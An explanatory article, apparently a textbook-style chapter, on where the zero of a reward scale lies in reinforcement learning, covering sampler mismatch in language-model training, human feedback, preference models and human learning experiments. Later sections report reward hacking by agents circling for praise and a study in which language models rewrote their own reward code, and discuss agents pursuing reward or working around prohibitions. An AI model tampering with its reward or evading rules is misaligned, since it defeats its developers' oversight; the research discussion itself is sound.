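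Marek and Ryabinin (2026) found in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that such small differences can do more damage than learning from a completely different model. They trained a 1.7B model on number puzzles, using a sampler whose weights they had slightly altered. With a fixed sampler, training was stable only with rewards of 1 and 0. When they updated the sampler along with the model, those rewards were the least stable, and subtracting the group average worked best.

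They attribute this reversal to feedback. Positive-only rewards pull the model towards the sampler, which is harmless if the sampler stays fixed. But if developers copy the trained model back into a sampler that always has the same error, the sampler moves too, and the error accumulates.

Subtracting the group average reduces this pull but doesn't eliminate it. The advantages add up to zero over all the answers in the group, but usually not over the answers that share a particular beginning. After a promising beginning, the average advantage is positive, so the update pulls the next token's probabilities towards the sampler's, while after a mistake the average is negative and the update pushes them away.

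Marek and Ryabinin's solution, score centring, subtracts the average direction of the update instead of the average reward. It replaces ∇ ln π(a) with

∇ ln π(a) − Σ μ(a′) ∇ ln π(a′)

This averages zero under the sampler, so adding a constant to the advantages no longer moves the policy on average. In the three-token example, drawing A now changes the preferences for A, B and C by +1/3, −1/3 and 0, and drawing B changes them by −2/3, +2/3 and 0. A is drawn twice as often as B, so the changes cancel on average.

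With a 30B model and a mildly imprecise sampler, training worked without any correction. With the least precise sampler, score centring reached 30 per cent training accuracy, the best importance-sampling method reached 12 per cent, and every other method ended below 5 per cent. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe so that its effects would appear in short runs. They expect milder mismatches to cause similar problems over longer runs, but did not test this directly.

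### How common sampling settings change entropy

Developers often restrict which tokens a model can generate. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The three-token example uses top-k sampling with k = 2. If the training code still calculates probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the sampler and the policy differ even when the current model generates every answer.

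Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) proved in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that when the sampler is sharper than the policy, adding a small positive constant to every advantage lowers entropy on average and adding a small negative one raises it. A sharper sampler shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely. Both forms of truncation sharpen the sampler, as does a sampling temperature below 1. A temperature above 1 flattens it and reverses both effects on entropy.

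Arnal and colleagues find that a high baseline, which corresponds to a negative constant, destroys entropy. The apparent conflict with the sign law arises because their theorem applies to the end of training with a fixed sampler that can produce every answer, while the sign law applies to one small update with a sampler derived from the current policy.

Subtracting the group average can still leave a constant shift because answers differ in length. If every token has equal weight, longer answers count for more, so the average advantage per token may not be zero. Wang and colleagues call this average the net advantage. Its sign can depend on how developers treat answers cut off at the length limit.

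Suppose a group contains four right answers and two wrong ones, each 500 tokens long, and two unfinished answers of 2,000 tokens each. Developers can count the unfinished answers as failures or mask them. Masking usually means including them as zeros in the group average but leaving them out of the update.

| Treatment of unfinished answers | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
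| Count as failures | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| Mask | +0.50 | −0.50 | None | +0.17 |
| Count as failures, length-weighted baseline | +0.71 | −0.29 | −0.29 | 0 |

Counting unfinished answers as failures adds many tokens with negative advantages, which pushes the policy away from the sampler. Masking removes those tokens, but the unfinished answers still lower the baseline, so the net advantage becomes positive. If developers also left these answers out of the baseline average, the net advantage would be zero in this example.

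In experiments with a 2B model and truncated sampling, masking lowered entropy, while counting unfinished answers as failures raised it. With exact sampling, the difference between the two shrank to about 3 per cent of its previous size. At a sampling temperature of 1.2 without truncation, the effects reversed in all three pairs of runs, as the theorem predicts.

### What the corrections remove

Wang and colleagues tested two corrections on a 9B model that had trained for 20 steps with truncated sampling and no correction. Its accuracy on 300 held-out problems was then 78.7 per cent. The next table shows the results after ten more steps, averaged over four runs. Unfinished answers counted as failures in every case.

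| Sampling and correction | Accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated, no correction | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated, length-weighted baseline | 83.5% | +0.016 |
| Truncated, renormalised probabilities | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Exact, no correction | 84.0% | +0.007 |

The length-weighted baseline improved accuracy by 8.2 points over the uncorrected method, and renormalising the probabilities improved it by 8.8. With exact sampling, changing the baseline made almost no difference, which suggests that the gain came from correcting the mismatch. Some of the gain may be recovery from damage during the first 20 steps.

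The length-weighted baseline makes the net advantage zero, which removes the part of the mismatch effect that depends on the baseline. Another part remains because wrong answers tend to include points where the model is less certain. Truncation discards more probability at those points, so the push away from the sampler after wrong answers outweighs the pull towards it after right ones.

Renormalisation removes both parts. The training program calculates probabilities over only the tokens that the sampler allowed, so the policy in the update matches the sampler exactly. For truncated sampling, this is mathematically the same as score centring.

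Per-token importance sampling doesn't solve the problem. In the three-token example, π/μ is 0.9 for both A and B, so the correction makes every update 10 per cent smaller but doesn't change its direction. Reweighting A and B can't make up for the missing draws of C. In the 2B experiments, this correction left 98 per cent of the difference in entropy between masking failures and counting them.

The remaining part matters more in longer runs. Pushing the policy away from a top-k sampler moves probability to tokens that the sampler discards. This makes the two differ more, which strengthens the next push. A pull towards the sampler instead weakens as the two become more alike.

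In 2B runs that counted unfinished answers as failures, entropy rose sharply after about 17 steps, and accuracy fell to zero by step 50. The length-weighted baseline delayed the rise by 17 or 18 steps, but accuracy still fell from 55.7 per cent at step 25 to 23.0 per cent at step 50. With renormalised probabilities, entropy stayed under control and accuracy was 69.2 per cent after 100 steps. A constant shift, recalculated for each batch to cancel the whole mismatch effect on entropy, worked about as well, and accuracy was 70.4 per cent.

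## Where the zero comes from when people supply the reward

When people praise or criticise an agent as it learns, each of them decides, usually without thinking about it, which behaviour deserves neither and so gets a reward of zero. People are also less consistent than an automatic check, which gives the same answer the same reward every time.

Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers tend to be generous. They reexamined two earlier experiments, in which 27 people had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 had taught one to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more praise than criticism in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave more praise than criticism.

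### Circling for praise

Suppose a trainer wants a robot to walk through a door, and going through the door ends the episode. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. When the robot is one step from the door, going through it earns only 1. Stepping back and forth forever earns −0.5 and +1 in alternation, for a discounted return of about 25 at γ = 0.99. The robot therefore does best by never going through the door, even though the trainer criticises every wrong step.

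A less far-sighted robot behaves better. At γ = 0.7, the loop is worth only 0.39, so the robot finishes. The loop is worth more than finishing when γ is above about 0.82.

Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. To test the effect of such loops, they fitted a reward model, which predicts a trainer's feedback, to the records of each of the 19 people who had taught the car. New agents then learned from these models for 4,000 episodes. At γ = 1, all 19 ended with the worst possible score, failing to reach the top within 400 steps, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The original trainers had taught an agent that considered only its immediate reward, so they never saw the circling and could not correct it.

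In a second experiment, people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 steps. They pressed one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1), and they could press repeatedly for emphasis. Each person trained a robot with one of five discount factors between 0 and 1. Training stopped after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

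Success became rarer as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models from the experiment, 35 contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who had given more punishment than reward.

How much reward people give depends partly on how the agent responds to it. Every trainer whose robot had a discount factor of 0 gave mostly rewards, but most of those whose robot had a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishments. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key worked.

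### Shorter sight or a task that continues

The simplest remedy is a low discount factor. Researchers had already begun to favour low values when agents learned from people, and Knox and Stone's results explain why this helped. But an agent that considers only the next reward can't learn the goal of the task, so the trainer has to approve every step.

Their other remedy is to make the task continuing by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reaches the goal, so that finishing no longer ends the praise. In the door example, a robot that always walks towards the door then earns +1 on every step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 25 for stepping back and forth.

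Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. The success rate was now similar at every discount factor below 1, and 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. The far-sighted robots had also learned more about the goal. When the experimenters started successfully trained robots from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water every time. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way, while none of the robots with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

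The continuing version worked less well with a planner that mostly updated its estimates for cells near the robot, as agents in larger tasks usually have to. The robot took 272 steps on average to first reach the water, compared with 93 when the planner updated every cell. This is probably because praise makes starting estimates of zero pessimistic, so the robot keeps to familiar cells. Knox and Stone therefore recommend low discount factors for current applications and continuing tasks for research on far-sighted agents.

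They rejected making all feedback negative. This would have gotten the robot to the water, but only because nothing else ended the episode. When they added a pit closer to the start, a robot with only negative feedback would have done best by falling into it.

### Feedback as a message about the last action

The trainer in the door example used "+1" to mean "that step was right", not as a reward for walking. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people generally use feedback this way.

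In the task, a virtual dog had to cross a three-by-three grid of tiles from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right. It had to go up the left side and along the top, avoiding a garden that covered the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

Of the 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that contained a positive circuit, a loop whose total reward is above zero. To determine how many treats make up for a shock, Ho and colleagues asked each participant which combinations of the two a dog would accept. One loop took the dog three correct steps along the path, then down through the garden and back to the start. It earned an average of 1.20, on a scale where the most generous response to a single move was 1.

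These trainers' responses averaged −0.03, so praise and criticism nearly balanced. Positive circuits can therefore arise even when trainers are not generous overall, as long as the praise for correct steps outweighs the criticism the agent receives on the way back to repeat them.

A further experiment let 180 people train dogs that learned from their feedback. Some of the dogs tried to maximise the total, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Others treated each response as evidence about what the trainer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

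P(target policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target policy) × P(target policy)

If a dog of this second kind gets a treat for stepping up, every policy that steps up from that tile becomes more probable. More treats for the same step make the dog more certain, but it doesn't value accumulating treats, so it has no reason to circle.

People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that interpreted feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The others kept collecting praise along the way. Their trainers did not reduce the praise in response, and gave slightly more of it to the dogs that were best at planning how to collect it. In simulations, though, a teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong moves could train every type of learner, including these dogs.

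People also seem to expect this kind of interpretation from others. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Feedback relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people respond differently to the same step depending on what the learner did before.

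Participants trained a virtual dog for three episodes, giving feedback between −50 and 50 after every step. In the first two episodes, the dog walked across forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third, every dog took the safe detour. Participants gave the first step of that detour an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden cells, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route.

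MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage. Suppose X and Y still give rewards of 10 and 11, and a third action, W, gives 9. If the agent almost always chooses W, its average reward is about 9, so X has an advantage of about +1. Once the agent has learned to choose Y, X has an advantage of about −1. A trainer who first praises X and later criticises it is consistent, because both judgements compare X with the agent's usual behaviour, which sets the zero.

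This suggests a simple learning rule, which MacGlashan and colleagues call COACH. It is REINFORCE with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward minus the baseline. The trainer has already done the subtraction, so the algorithm doesn't need to estimate a baseline. If the feedback equals the true advantage on average, the update follows the policy gradient. In a demonstration, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method would work for the general public.

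The sum of such feedback is a poor objective for an agent to maximise, because advantages average zero under the current policy, whether that policy is good or bad. An agent that always chooses W and one that always chooses Y both have an average advantage of zero, so the total doesn't show which is better. If the trainer's expectations lag behind, as they did with the dogs, the total measures recent improvement instead of performance.

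Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER, avoids adding up feedback over time but still assumes that the same action always deserves the same number. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can fail. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one small reward for this, and it drove forward, because the small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate for staying still below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

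Exact advantages would not produce the positive circuits that Ho and colleagues found. Without discounting or random outcomes, the advantage of a step is r + V(s′) − V(s). The values cancel around a circuit and leave only the real rewards, which are negative if every step has a time penalty. People's feedback only partly behaves like an exact advantage. When Ho and colleagues' participants trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row, their praise for correct steps shrank but did not disappear.

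### Comparisons do not fix the zero

Developers can avoid asking for numbers by showing people two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better. They then fit a reward model to the answers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians introduced in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the model's total rewards for the two options. If they are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 per cent of the time. As with softmax preferences, adding a constant c to both totals multiplies every term by exp(c), which cancels.

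Rewards of 102 and 101, or of −8 and −9, therefore predict the same 73 per cent preference. No number of comparisons can show which of these reward models is right. The size of the gap is still meaningful, because a gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73 per cent preference.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to video games and simulated robots. People compared clips of one or two seconds, and the model scored each clip by adding up its rewards at each step. Because the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined", the researchers shifted them to an average of zero. They also scaled them to a constant standard deviation.

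In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) chose a more meaningful zero for language models. They trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, so that it gave each summary of an online post a single score. They then shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which meant that a summary with a positive score was better than a typical reference.

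When a model writes one complete answer to a prompt and gets one score, the constant is harmless in principle because it adds the same amount to every answer, long or short, and so doesn't change which is best. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the constant doesn't affect the trade-off between score and penalty either.

The offset can still add noise to the updates if the baseline doesn't remove it. A single shift for the whole reward model may not be enough, because people only compare answers to the same prompt. Scores of 5 and 6 on one prompt and −3 and −2 on another would fit the comparisons as well as 5 and 6 on both. Subtracting a single average over all prompts would then fail, as it does in tasks with several states. GRPO's group average removes a separate constant for each prompt, so systems that use it don't need a centred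 reward model for this purpose.

### When the missing zero matters

The constant no longer cancels if people compare clips of different lengths and the model assigns a reward to every step. Adding 0.1 to each step raises the total of a 20-step clip by 1 more than that of a 10-step clip, which turns a predicted tie into a 73 per cent preference for the longer clip. Such comparisons contain information about the constant, but if people favour longer clips for an unrelated reason, the fitted constant will reflect that preference too.

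Comparing clips of equal length avoids this problem but creates another if the agent later works on a task that can end. A learned reward with an extra 0.2 per step fits those comparisons just as well as one without it, but the extra reward can make a robot avoid its goal to keep the episode going. Shifting the rewards to average zero picks one of these reward functions, but it doesn't show whether the people who made the comparisons wanted the robot to finish.

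Researchers often avoid the issue by making every episode equally long, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* suggests that researchers may do this partly because the method performs badly when episode lengths vary.

Fixed scores cause problems even with one answer per prompt. Suppose developers want to discourage a language model from running into its length limit, so they give every unfinished answer a score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. The next table shows a group of eight answers: two poor, two typical, two good and two unfinished. The three reward models' scores differ only by a constant, so the models predict the same choices between finished answers. Each advantage is an answer's score minus the group average.

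| Scores for poor, typical and good answers | Score for unfinished answers | Advantages of poor, typical and good answers | Advantage of unfinished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | −0.25, +0.75, +1.75 | −2.25 |
| −3, −2, −1 | −1 | −1.25, −0.25, +0.75 | +0.75 |
| 9, 10, 11 | −1 | +1.75, +2.75, +3.75 | −8.25 |

A score of −1 discourages unfinished answers only if finished answers usually score higher, as they do with the first model. With the second, −1 matches the best finished answer's score, so training makes unfinished answers more likely. With the third, the penalty is so large that it pulls the group average below the score of every finished answer, and training reinforces even the poor ones. Subtracting the group average can't fix this, because the constant applies to only six of the eight answers.

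Stiennon and colleagues set the zero at the average score of the reference answers. On that scale, a finished answer that scores −1, the same as the penalty, would lose to an answer that scores zero 73 per cent of the time. The penalty would still fail on prompts where the model's finished answers score below −1, which is most likely early in training.

Developers could instead subtract 1 from the reward model's own score for each unfinished answer. The constant is then part of all eight scores and cancels, provided the reward model gives sensible scores to unfinished text. Verifiable rewards avoid the problem because their scale is fixed. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, an unfinished answer that earns 0 can never score higher than a finished one.

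### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Christiano and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts a tie, but most people would prefer the first clip.

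*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* works out what happens if people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. This quantity, the optimal advantage, is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other. Each step away from the goal wastes two steps, one to go and one to return, so the second clip totals −4 and the first totals zero. The formula then predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

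The optimal advantage sets zero at the best possible behaviour, so no action can score above it. MacGlashan and colleagues instead compare an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so even a mediocre action can earn praise.

A reward model trained on such preferences learns the optimal advantage, although its developers think they have learned a reward. If it learned the advantage exactly, the mistake would be harmless. The best action in every state would have a reward of zero and all others would have a lower reward, so an agent with any discount factor would maximise its return by choosing the best action each time. Using the optimal advantage as the reward is potential-based shaping, with each state's best achievable value as the potential. Learning would also be faster, because the rewards would show which action is best in each state.

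In practice, the comparisons don't determine the constant, and the model makes errors. An agent that walks into a wall and doesn't move wastes one step, so the action has an optimal advantage of −1. If the model's estimates are all too high by 1.1, walking into the wall earns 0.1 every time. Without discounting, an agent that treats these estimates as rewards can repeat the action forever and collect unlimited reward. If the estimates are too low, every loop loses reward and the agent prefers to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going.

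To test this, the researchers trained reward models on simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. One agent treated the model's output as a reward to accumulate, and another chose the action with the highest output in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. The sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent would do better in 73 of these, and both agents were close to optimal in the other two.

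As a remedy, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* suggests letting clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero for each further step. The model can then learn something about where zero lies from comparisons between a clip whose episode has ended and one whose episode has not. In 30 grid worlds, this moved the highest output in each state closer to zero, especially with more data, but did not make it exactly zero. The paper therefore still warns of arbitrary biases towards ending or continuing episodes.

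The distinction also changes how to interpret training chatbots on human preferences. A conversation has many turns, but developers of systems such as ChatGPT treated each reply as a separate task and ignored its effect on later turns. This is hard to justify if the learned score is a reward. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the reply's later effects, so choosing the reply with the highest score is the right policy for the whole conversation.

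The evidence for this interpretation is indirect, since the grid-world preferences came from a program that judged clips by their optimal advantage. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that real people's choices were better explained by assuming they judged clips this way than by assuming they added up rewards. The choice of interpretation would matter if developers began adding up the scores over a conversation. A constant of +0.5 per reply would then reward the chatbot for keeping the conversation going, and a constant of −0.5 would reward it for ending early. Comparisons between two replies to the same message could not reveal either constant.

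## Whether reward and punishment teach different aims

Suppose two designers want a robot to carry trays around a wet patch on the floor instead of through it. One gives a reward of 1 for going round and 0 for going through. The other gives 0 for going round and −1 for going through. The difference in reward between the routes is the same, but most people would call the first scheme reward and the second punishment. If the two robots learn different aims, they may behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

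### The case that only differences matter

The second scheme is the first with an offset of −1. Both have the same difference between rewards and, provided the robot can't change how long the task lasts, the same best policy. On this view, there is no principled distinction between a small reward and a punishment.

Critics accept this for optimal policies but not for learned ones. They argue that a positive update when a robot goes round strengthens whatever computation produced that action, while a negative update when it goes through weakens the computation responsible. These changes may carry over differently to new situations.

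Whether an optimal agent should seek or avoid a choice depends on how the expected reward compares with what the agent could get elsewhere, not on whether that reward is positive or negative. For example, the agent should avoid a room that offers 10 or 11 if the corridor offers 12, and should enter a room that offers −10 or −9 if the corridor offers −12.

### Reward as a multiplier

The critics' reply draws on a view of reward that Turner (2022) defends in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In REINFORCE and similar methods, the reward multiplies an update. Turner compares this to chiselling and argues that, although reward shapes the network, the trained network need not represent or pursue reward.

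In an early version of the essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. A positive update makes an action more likely in similar situations by changing any parameters that affect its probability, including some that had no influence on the original choice.

The proof that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged is a stronger objection to the critics' view. It applies to every parameter of a neural network, not just to a table of preferences. The next table shows how the robot's preference for going round changes under each scheme, with a learning rate of 1.

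| Probability of going round | Rewards of 1 and 0 | Rewards of 0 and −1 | Average change, both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.5 on half of draws | +0.5 on half of draws | +0.25 |
| 99% | +0.01 on 99% of draws | +0.99 on 1% of draws | +0.0099 |

The first robot learns only when it goes round, and the second only when it goes through. Late in training, reward produces many tiny updates and punishment produces a few large ones, but the average update is the same. If both designers subtract the average reward as a baseline, even the individual updates are identical.

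With small enough steps and enough samples, the two robots would therefore learn the same policy, including its behaviour in rooms they have never seen. Any difference has to come from large steps, limited samples, the optimiser or data from another policy, all of which are common in practice. An agent that strengthens whatever it tries first can settle on one of several equally good habits, and the others might have generalised differently. So the sign of the reward can affect what a particular agent learns, but this doesn't show that reward generally teaches one kind of aim and punishment another.

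### Whether agents come to pursue reward itself

A trained agent might also learn to pursue reward for its own sake. Where zero lies on the reward scale would then affect its plans, for instance by giving it a reason to keep running or to stop.

*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this is not the default outcome. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button, because the resulting update would make it care less about rubbish.

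Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would tend to favour the first strategy. Lukas Finnveden added that this is especially plausible if reward often differs slightly from any other target, because reasoning about reward would then keep giving the agent a small advantage.

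Wei Dai suggested that the change might begin when an agent that can observe its own reward becomes curious about the number and considers trying to raise it. Even if the agent decided not to try, a slight change that made it try would increase its reward. Quintin Pope replied that policy gradients can't reinforce a direction that the agent never explores. Matthew Gray thought that training could strengthen even a slight initial tendency to seek reward.

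Turner agrees that agents may acquire a weaker, secondary interest in reward. A 2023 note limits the essay's claims to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, so the dispute is partly about which training methods developers will use.

Experiments with trained models have tested parts of this dispute. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a platform game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They had learned to pursue something that accompanied reward during training, as one would expect from Turner's account.

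Denison and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for the opposite concern. They trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasing opportunities to cheat. In a final test that it had not been trained on, a model rewrote its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials. This shows that training can lead to reward tampering, but not that reward had become the model's main aim. Neither experiment compared positive rewards with equivalent penalties.

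### Positive values and prohibitions

In a short essay written as TurnTrout, Turner argues that developers should train an AI system to protect people instead of training it not to kill them. In Turner's account, an agent that seeks juice tends to end up near juice, where it gets more reward, which makes its juice-seeking stronger and more sophisticated. An agent that obeys a rule against killing gets no similar series of rewards, so the rule stays simple. The agent's other aims may be easier to achieve without the rule, so the agent could favour plans that get around it. Turner presents this as a guess based on intuition.

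The example of the tray-carrying robot suggests that the sign of the reward does not determine which aim an agent learns. If p is the probability of going round, the robot's average update is p(1 − p) under both schemes. This is also the variance in reward caused by the robot's own choices. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the robot always takes the same route.

Juice-seeking would stop developing for the same reason if the agent always carried juice or lived in a desert with none. An agent could get plenty of training in a rule against harming people if accidental harm were common in its environment.

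Seeking juice creates further opportunities for training, whereas obeying a prohibition usually doesn't. This is a difference between approaching something and avoiding it, and designers can encourage either with rewards of either sign. For example, they could give the agent −1 for every minute without juice and 0 for every minute it drinks. In a task that never ends, this has the same best policy as giving 0 and +1.

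Prohibitions also tend to leave more options open. One beacon to walk towards is enough to guide someone to a spot in a field, while beacons to avoid would have to surround the spot. A rule that forbids a few outcomes permits almost everything else, so following it seldom requires much planning. But some prohibitions do require planning. Someone who never wants to eat mouldy food has to check the fridge, throw things out and buy fresh food.

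A direct test would train otherwise identical models in the same situations with the same reward differences, changing only where zero falls on the reward scale. Researchers could then compare how the models behaved when breaking the rule would serve another aim. Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only experiments don't settle the question, because they measured the accuracy and variety of answers to mathematics problems.

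### A built-in zero in people

People experience some outcomes as good, some as bad and some as neutral. If only differences between rewards matter, it is not obvious why people have a neutral point. A participant in an online discussion among AI researchers suggested that the neutral point is a built-in baseline that reduces noise. Evolution would have set it near the average reward in our ancestors' environment, and people would adjust it only imperfectly when circumstances change. On this account, positive and negative motivation are not fundamentally different.

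Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Chung and colleagues showed that two baselines can produce equally noisy updates and opposite behaviour. An animal with a baseline that is too low would find almost everything rewarding and stick with whatever it was doing, while one with a baseline that is too high would keep switching. Bacteria such as *E. coli* use this difference when they look for food, swimming straight for longer while conditions improve and turning in a random direction sooner when conditions worsen.

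Experiments can test whether people subtract a reference value when they learn, and whether that value is fixed. In *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015) asked 28 people to choose between abstract symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. Each choice won either €0.50 or nothing in some pairs, and lost either €0.50 or nothing in the others. The better symbol in each pair had a 75 per cent chance of the better outcome, and the worse symbol had a 25 per cent chance. For half the pairs, people also saw the outcome they would have got from the other symbol.

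Each person completed four sessions, with 24 choices per pair in each. They then saw the symbols from the last session in every possible pairing and chose the one they thought was more valuable, without feedback. The table shows each symbol's average payoff in cents, before and after subtracting the average of its pair.

| Symbol | Average payoff | Pair average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 | +25 | +12.5 |
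| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 | +25 | −12.5 |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 | −25 | +12.5 |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 | −25 | −12.5 |

People learned equally well from gains and losses, but in the final test they made a mistake that the last column predicts. Among symbols learned with full feedback, they chose the one that lost 25 per cent of the time more often than the one that won 25 per cent of the time, even though the second was worth 25 cents more on average.

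The subtraction also helps explain how people learn to avoid losses. Avoiding a loss pays nothing, so someone who learned only from absolute payoffs would get no positive reinforcement for it. But relative to a pair average of −25 cents, a payoff of zero is a gain of 25 cents. This complicates Turner's argument about prohibitions, because successful avoidance can keep acting as a reward. The effect lasts in Palminteri and colleagues' model because the reference is the average of both symbols, even if the person rarely chooses the worse one. If the reference were the person's own average payoff, it would rise as they got better at avoiding losses, and the gain would shrink.

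Brain scans showed a similar pattern. With feedback on only the chosen symbol, activity in the ventral striatum reflected wins and activity in the anterior insula reflected losses. With full feedback, the ventral striatum also responded to avoided losses, and the insula's response to losses faded. Whether the brain treated an outcome as a reward therefore depended partly on whether the person also saw the result of the unchosen symbol.

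### How far the zero moves

Subtracting the full pair average would make the symbol that loses 25 per cent of the time look as good as the one that wins 75 per cent of the time. But participants in Palminteri and colleagues' study clearly preferred the winning symbol, so they had kept some information about absolute value.

*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues, 2018) measured this mixture in 60 people, using a similar task with stakes of either €1 or 10 cents. In the final test, people chose the better symbol from the 10-cent winning pair in 71 per cent of its comparisons and the worse symbol from the €1 winning pair in 41 per cent, although the first was worth 7.5 cents on average and the second 25 cents. They also chose the better symbol from the 10-cent losing pair more often than the worse one from the 10-cent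 winning pair.

The model that best explained these choices combines two versions of each payoff:

learned reward = ω × relative payoff + (1 − ω) × absolute payoff

The relative payoff is 1 for the better outcome in a pair and 0 for the worse one, whatever the stakes. The absolute payoff is in euros. The average weight ω was 0.5, which makes winning 10 cents count as 0.55 and winning €1 count as 1. A 75 per cent chance of 10 cents is then worth 0.41 and a 25 per cent chance of €1 is worth 0.25, which reproduces the mistake of preferring the 10-cent option.

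People with a higher ω made better choices in the 10-cent pairs during learning but worse ones in the final test. Similarly, a baseline can help an agent learn which action is best in each state, but the resulting preferences are not meant for comparing actions from different states.

These results suggest that people use something like a baseline, but not that it is entirely built in. The pairs appeared in mixed order, so a single fixed zero can't explain the choices. The model also puts payoffs of different sizes on the same scale, which subtraction alone can't do. A later study, *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, likewise found evidence that people adjust to the range of payoffs in each context.

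Rats make the same kind of mistake. In an experiment by Ferguson and colleagues, described in Bordeaux Neurocampus' *Humans and Rats* (2026), people and rats learned to choose between options A and B, and between options C and D. B was the worse option in the first pair but still had a higher chance of reward than C, the better option in the second. Both species later preferred C to B.

### Other explanations for the same mistakes

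Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* that people mainly prefer what they have often chosen before. In their model, each choice strengthens the tendency to repeat it in that context, whatever the outcome. This strengthening resembles the committal updates that positive-only rewards produce.

Researchers tested whether people's choices follow relative value by giving two symbols the same 70 per cent chance of a reward. The first appeared 50 times alongside a symbol with a 50 per cent chance, and the second appeared 30 times alongside one with a 40 per cent chance. The second symbol was further above the average for its pair, so it had the higher relative value. But when the two were first shown together, 71 per cent of the 49 participants chose the first, which they had seen more often. In similar tasks where both pairs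 appeared equally often, 73 per cent had chosen the symbol with the higher relative value.

Wagner and colleagues also reanalysed six earlier data sets, including both of Bavard and colleagues' experiments. The repetition model gave the best overall fit in all but two of the old and new data sets. However, people choose a symbol more often if they already value it, so a link between frequency and preference doesn't prove that repetition causes the preference. In the test with unequal frequencies, the extra trials also gave people more chances to learn the first symbol's value.

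*Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes instead that people give themselves an internal reward for reaching a goal, such as getting the best available outcome. Avoiding a loss would then be rewarding even if people didn't subtract an average. Several learning rules can produce the same mistakes, so the final choices alone don't show that people use a baseline.

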